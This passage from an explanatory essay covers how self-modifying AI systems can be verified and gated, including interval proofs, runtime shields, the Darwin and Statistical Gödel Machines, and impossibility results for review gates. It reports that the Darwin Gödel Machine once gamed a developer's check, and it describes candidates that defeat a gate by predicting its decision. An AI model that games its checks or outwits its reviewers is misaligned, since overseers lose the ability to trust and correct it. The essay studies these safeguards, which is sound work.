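The engineers cannot just extend the range to include (1.1, 0.7), because it would then also contain (1.1, 1.0), which gives 2.1. They can allow a larger w<sub>1</sub> only by lowering the limit on w<sub>2</sub>. A new proof for w<sub>1</sub> in [0.9, 1.2] and w<sub>2</sub> in [0.5, 0.8] would cover the update. In a deep network, uncertainty about each weight also adds to the uncertainty in later layers, so wider intervals soon make the bounds too loose to prove anything useful.

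Wei and Liu tested the method on a four-layer network, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, that predicts a person's next movements from recent ones. The predicted speeds and accelerations had to stay within set limits while the network kept learning. Verification from scratch took 11.55 seconds per update on average. Reusing the old case splits cut this to 3.9 seconds, and adding weight intervals cut it to 0.43 seconds. When only the last layer changed, the time fell from 11.4 seconds to 0.12, because the verifier could also keep its bounds for the earlier layers.

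These times are short enough for some systems to check every update before using it. But with or without the speed-up, the verifier proved the property for only about 93% of the input set and left the rest undecided, so the network could still have violated its limits there. The updates were also small, changing each weight by at most about 0.0005 at a time, and the speed-up shrank when Wei and Liu made larger changes.

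The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses pre-approved bounds for medical devices that contain AI, though it relies on tests instead of proofs. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer can instead submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA's guidance *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (finalised in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025) recommends that the plan describe the planned modifications, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

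Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission if it follows the agreed procedure. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary rules and may need a new review even if it is harmless, like the update to (1.1, 0.7). The FDA's approach can cover networks far too large to verify. However, a modification that passes its tests has met the agreed standard only on the test data, while the interval proof covers every input and every weight in the range.

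### What current verifiers can handle

Verifiers have improved a great deal since these incremental methods appeared. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million in VGG16, an image classifier on which α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems.

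A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Some of the VGG16 problems allowed changes to only a single pixel. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of 60 problems that used much smaller image classifiers but were chosen to be hard. It also solved 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Today's language models are also transformers, whose operations are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 problems, but the benchmark's designers warn that the benchmark may not expose unsound verifiers, and ACT gave wrong answers on other benchmarks.

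Verifiers have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. The competition treats each problem as new, so its scores do not measure re-checking after an update. Some entrants' developers do work on changing weights. The latest version of one tool, NNV, can handle perturbed weights, and *ModelStar*, an April 2026 paper cited by Ladner and colleagues, addresses the same problem.

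Results for language models remain much narrower. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calculates guaranteed bounds for attention, the operation that determines how much each word draws on the others, in the first two layers of GPT-2. The 2019 model has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16. The bounds cover only this internal step, for small changes to a few inputs, and do not limit what the model will write.

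Proving something about all possible texts is harder still. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier may have to try every input if it only observes a model's answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10<sup>94</sup> texts of 20 tokens. A verifier can avoid trying them all by examining the model's internals and limiting the inputs to a set with a simple formal description, but ordinary conversation has no such description.

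### Shielding an unverified learner

Engineers can also leave the learner unverified and instead verify a fixed program, called a runtime shield, that lets the learner's safe actions through and replaces unsafe ones. For the water tank, a learner of any size could decide when to run the pump, while the shield switches the pump off whenever the level is above 98 litres. The original proof then shows that the tank never overflows, whatever the learner has learned. Alshiekh and colleagues developed this approach for learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2018), where an algorithm constructs the shield from a formal specification and a simplified model of the environment.

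Updating the learner cannot affect such a proof, but the proof's assumptions about the environment can still be false, as with the delivery robot on the wet loading dock. Suppose that robot travels at 2 m/s and can brake at 4 m/s² on a dry floor. It needs v²/2a = 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres to stop, so its shield starts braking half a metre from an obstacle. If a wet floor reduces the braking rate to 1 m/s², the robot needs 2 metres. The shield still brakes when its specification requires, but the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.7 m/s.

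The engineers could design the shield for the wettest floor they expect, but the robot would then brake 2 metres from every obstacle and might be useless in a narrow corridor. The shield also needs the distance to the obstacle. If a neural network estimates that distance from camera images, the robot's safety also depends on the network, so the engineers still have to verify a learned component.

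### Proofs about ordinary code

A shield is ordinary code, and proofs about ordinary code have taken a lot of work. Verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel, for example, took about 20 person-years. Language models may reduce this work because they can write both programs and proofs. Two researchers at Stony Brook University have already used the coding agent Claude Code to write a neural network verifier, Vibecheck, in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition.

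A separate program can check every step of a proof, so engineers would not have to trust the model that writes it. They would still have to check that the theorem states the property they want. If proofs become easy enough to produce, developers could require a new one each time they change a shield, a gate or the code that connects a model to its tools.

Easier proofs about code would not by themselves lead to proofs about the behaviour of large learned models. Nobody has defined a harmful answer as precisely as programmers can define a memory error. Programmers also divide code into functions with particular purposes, so a fact proved about one function can help with the proof about the next. Training produces billions of weights without any such division, and researchers rarely know a short reason why a model behaves well on every input. Without such a reason, even an excellent writer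 of proofs must rely on bounds and case splits, and the bounds become too loose or the cases too numerous long before a network reaches the size of a modern language model.

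## Deciding which self-modifications to accept

A system that keeps modifying itself needs a rule for deciding which changes to adopt. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a very strict one in 2003 with the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. The machine has axioms that describe its code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. Alongside its ordinary work, it searches for proofs about possible rewrites, and it adopts a rewrite only when it finds a proof that doing so has higher expected utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite.

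The axioms can include probabilities, so the machine can reason about an uncertain world. A rewrite that leaves later decisions to proofs in the same theory would run into the Löbian obstacle. But the machine would first have to prove that the rewrite is beneficial, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider impossible in practice for most changes. For example, a new testing tool may help one coding agent and confuse another, depending on the task and on how the agent's language model was trained. A proof would have to predict how the model will use the tool, and nobody can derive that from the model's weights.

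### Benchmarks in place of proofs

The Darwin Gödel Machine replaces the proof with a test. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a fixed language model and the Python code that runs it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive. That agent reads the logs of its benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new version on a coding benchmark. Over 80 rounds, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

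The archive keeps every new agent that compiles and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version may lead to a good one later. A higher score only makes an agent more likely to become the next parent. The system's developers also reported that in one case it gamed one of their checks instead of fixing the underlying problem.

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks the signals that self-improving systems use to judge their own changes. Proof checkers are at the top because they never accept a false improvement, and a model's confidence in its own answers is at the bottom. But the more reliable signals cover fewer tasks.

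### An error budget for many updates

Benchmark scores vary by chance, so a system that tries many changes will find some that only look better. If it tests 40 useless changes independently, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>40</sup>, or about 87%.

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, control this by spreading a fixed error budget over all the tests. With a total budget of 5%, the k-th test may have an error probability of at most

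α<sub>k</sub> = 0.05 / [k(k + 1)].

The first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of wrongly accepting a change, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%, however many tests there are. The probability of at least one error is no larger than their sum, so with probability at least 95% the system never accepts a change that fails to improve the chosen score. This holds only if the system fixes the candidate and the test before it draws new data, and cannot alter the evaluator or the record of how much of the 5% it has used.

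Wu and colleagues tested the Statistical Gödel Machine on a program that adjusts how finely it computes integrals, using 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program adopted every change that looked better on eight sample tasks, it accepted a harmful one in 76.5% of runs. With the Statistical Gödel Machine, it accepted none and finished with a success rate of 77.7% instead of 75.8%, but needed about nine times as many evaluations. However, testing each change at the 5% level without a shared error budget also let no harmful changes through, and it took slightly fewer evaluations. With a stricter accuracy requirement, even the simple rule accepted no harmful changes, so the extra evaluations had no benefit.

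In a simulation with random gains and losses, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from 3.4–4.0% to at most 0.2%, but nearly all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes that had no effect. It also led to fewer good changes being accepted in every setting. A change with a small real benefit had a 28.7% chance of passing a test at the 5% level, but only a 4.6% chance at the stricter level the budget left for the tenth test.

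The method has also been tested on two updates to an image classifier. It accepted the first, which gained 11.9 percentage points in 25,000 fresh comparisons, and rejected the second, whose apparent gain of 0.4 points disappeared on new data. Two decisions are too few to establish the error rate over hundreds of updates. The revised paper also no longer describes earlier gains on two other tasks, CIFAR-10 and LunarLander, as certified, because their plotted lower bounds were below zero.

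Wu and colleagues also prove that if the evidence available in each test is limited in a certain technical sense, and the error allowances have a finite sum, the system will accept only finitely many changes, however long it runs. Collecting more evidence for later tests may avoid this, but those tests then require more resources.

### Why no gate is both sound and complete

More data reduces a gate's mistakes, but no gate can avoid them for every possible program. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that a gate that always reaches a decision cannot be both sound (accepting only improvements) and complete (accepting all improvements).

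Their proof uses a very simple score. A program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 when its input is 0. Otherwise it scores 0. The current program p outputs 0, so its score is 0. Given any gate that always halts, one can write a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

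If the gate accepts q, then q scores 0, which is no better than p, so the gate is not sound. If the gate rejects q, then q scores 1, which is an improvement on p, so the gate is not complete. The candidate q can refer to its own code because of Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about programs. Moser and colleagues also give a version of the proof in Lean, a program that checks every step.

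Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result is close to Rice's theorem of 1953, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate by computing the gate's decision in advance. A learning system that can predict its reviewer might be able to defeat review in a similar way. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but the candidate still exists. Making the gate's decision partly random doesn't help either, if its error probability must stay below one third. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

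Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. The Gödel machine is a more useful sound gate because it accepts whatever it can prove beneficial. But Moser and colleagues show that every gate of this kind misses infinitely many improvements.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses Rice's theorem to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it will still be safe after its next self-modification. Some systems can still be proved safe. The tank controller, for example, stays provably safe however often it changes its threshold behind a fixed gate. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that safety can be certified to persist only in a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

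### A rising score with falling performance

The impossibility proof relies on programs that may run for any length of time. The gate can run every candidate if it measures only what each one does within T steps and considers a finite list, with a time limit for producing each candidate. It then finds a candidate that improves on this limited score if the list contains one, and never selects one that doesn't. The self-referring candidate no longer works as a counterexample, because it would have to run the whole gate within T steps, and the gate needs more than T.

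But the limited score may differ from the one that matters. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls. With six tasks and a time limit, it looks like this:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| After update 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
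| After update 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| After update 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another that was already too slow to finish within the test's time limit. This can happen without any candidate deceiving the gate. Moser and colleagues recommend testing each update with a short time limit and occasionally using a longer one, which would reveal the loss.

### How risk builds up

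Small risks add up over many changes, which was Yudkowsky's argument for proofs. If a gate lets through 1% of unsafe proposals, the probability that it stops all of 100 independent unsafe proposals is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.37. To keep the total risk finite over an unlimited number of proposals, the gate has to become stricter over time. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) calculates how many safe changes the gate must then reject.

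Suppose the gate gives each proposal a safety score and accepts those above a cut-off. The scores of safe and unsafe proposals both follow normal distributions, with averages one standard deviation apart. If the gate accepts a fraction δ of unsafe proposals, the largest fraction of safe ones it can accept is

Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(δ) + 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With δ = 1%, this gives about 9%. Reducing δ to 0.01% lowers it to about 0.3%. A gate strict enough to be safe over thousands of proposals therefore rejects nearly every safe change as well.

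Scrivens proves that this eventually stops improvement if the false acceptance rate shrinks at least as fast as 1/n<sup>p</sup> for some p above 1, where n counts the proposals. The expected number of safe changes accepted is then finite. If the rates shrink more slowly but still have a finite sum, such as 1/(n ln² n), a gate may be able to accept safe changes forever, though it would still accept very few of them. For the distributions above, if the false acceptance rates add up to 1 over a million proposals, the gate can accept at most about 87 safe changes, even if every proposal is safe.

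These figures assume a fixed overlap between safe and unsafe proposals. If the overlap comes from noisy measurements, the gate can reduce it by averaging repeated measurements, though this does not help if the gate is measuring the wrong thing. The average of 16 independent measurements has a quarter of the original spread, which puts the two distributions four standard deviations apart. With δ = 0.01%, the gate could then accept about 61% of safe changes.

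### Staying close to a safe starting point

Scrivens's alternative is to prove that a whole region of parameter settings is safe. Engineers first verify one setting θ<sub>0</sub> and find its safety margin m, which is how far its behaviour is from violating the requirement. They also need a Lipschitz constant L, an upper limit on how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the parameters. Every setting inside the ball of radius r = m/L around θ<sub>0</sub> is then safe. The gate accepts only these settings, so it never accepts an unsafe one if m and L are correct.

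For a tank controller with a threshold of 97, the highest possible level is 99 litres, so m = 1. Moving the threshold by one litre moves the highest level by one litre, so L = 1 and r = 1. The gate accepts thresholds between 96 and 98. It rejects 95, which is also safe.

Moser and colleagues prove that no gate for arbitrary programs can be both sound and complete. Scrivens's result is compatible with this theorem because the gate is sound but incomplete, so it rejects some safe modifications.

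The ball gate can reach zero false acceptances without rejecting everything because its designers have proved that the ball contains no unsafe settings. The theorem about classifiers doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that any group of proposals the gate could accept, if it contains safe ones, also contains some unsafe ones. Scrivens instead presents the result as a difference between verifiers, which can reach zero false acceptances without rejecting everything, and classifiers, which cannot. But checking whether a setting lies inside a ball is also a kind of classification.

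Scrivens tested the method on GPT-2, changing only 147,456 added parameters. A setting of these parameters counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 settings sampled inside the ball passed, as did 92 of 100 sampled outside it. The gate accepted about 35% of safe changes. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of almost 6%, and low perplexity doesn't mean a model's answers are harmless.

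The guarantee for GPT-2 also depends on an estimate of L. Scrivens measured how perplexity changed in 100 random directions and multiplied the result by five as a safety margin. But in a space with 147,456 dimensions, the slope in a random direction is typically only about 1/384 (1/√147,456) of the steepest slope, so multiplying by five does not guarantee an upper limit on L. The estimate would have allowed a radius of about 97 (16.31/0.168). Scrivens used a much smaller radius of 2.53, set by a separate cap, which makes the test more cautious but does not prove the bound. When Scrivens calculated L from a formula instead, the ball had room for only 3.5 training steps for GPT-2 and 2.3 for a model with 7 billion parameters.

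A fixed ball doesn't allow unlimited improvement. If performance can change by at most K per unit of distance, no setting in the ball can beat the starting point by more than K × r. Scrivens counts progress as unlimited if the expected number of accepted safe changes is infinite, but a controller that switches its threshold between 96.5 and 97.5 forever would meet that standard without getting better.

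To go further, engineers must verify a new centre and draw a new ball around it. If the tank controller moves to 97.9, its margin shrinks to 0.1 litres, and the new ball again ends at 98. Repeating this can bring the controller closer to the limit without crossing it. In a system with a larger safe region, a chain of balls could extend much further, but each ball needs a verified centre and a valid value of L.

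### When the checker gets worse or changes

All these methods rely on a checker that works. A learned checker can become less accurate even if nobody alters it, because the system it judges changes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) found that a fixed judge of an image generator's output agreed less with an outside panel as the generator trained. Retraining the judge on examples it had labelled itself helped only briefly, and the peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, similarly describes a verifier with no answer key that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

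When a system can write or replace its own checker, one bad checker can affect everything the system learns afterwards. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot experiment in which an agent saved a program for recognising success. The program later marked 699 attempts as successful, but 91% of them had failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, while two similar runs without the program reached 15.5% and 23.6%. The paper does not report that the program was ever accurate, so it may have been bad from the start rather than deteriorated. One run also cannot establish how much of the difference the program caused.

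A new checker can't be relied on to approve itself, since a checker that accepts everything would also accept itself. A checker can end up accepting everything by accident. In *MedForge-RSI* (2026), a study of a self-improving detector of faked medical images, a five-character programming error made the old and new versions tie in every comparison. The gate treated ties as passes, so it accepted every proposal for a batch of runs. The main evaluation used different code and showed nothing unusual. In a separate failure, the system began to score near zero with or without the proposed change, so the gate could no longer distinguish good changes from bad ones. In response, the researchers added a health check that treats a test as unreliable if the unmodified system reproduces less than 70% of the predictions it is known to get right.

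*Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (Soni, 2026) requires this kind of test. Soni's checker searches every reachable state of a small model of the system's control logic. Each safety property comes with deliberately broken versions of the model, and the checker itself fails if it misses the fault in any of them. For the gate that accepts self-improvements, the model has 72 possible inputs, and the checker caught all five broken versions. The system cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. It may tighten its safety policy automatically, but a person must approve any loosening.

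In a trial with a small language model, Soni's gate accepted a change that raised accuracy from 20% to 70% and rejected one that only made the model more confident. The exhaustive checks cover at most 291 states of simplified models and leave out the learned components. Soni evaluated the system without outside reviewers.

Broken models also reveal only the kinds of failure that somebody thought to build in. They could expose a gate that accepts everything, but they may miss a learned judge whose assessments slowly stop matching the system. To address that problem, Luo and colleagues recommend judging a new checker by evidence that the update cannot change, such as physical trials kept separate from training, write-protected measurements and human review.
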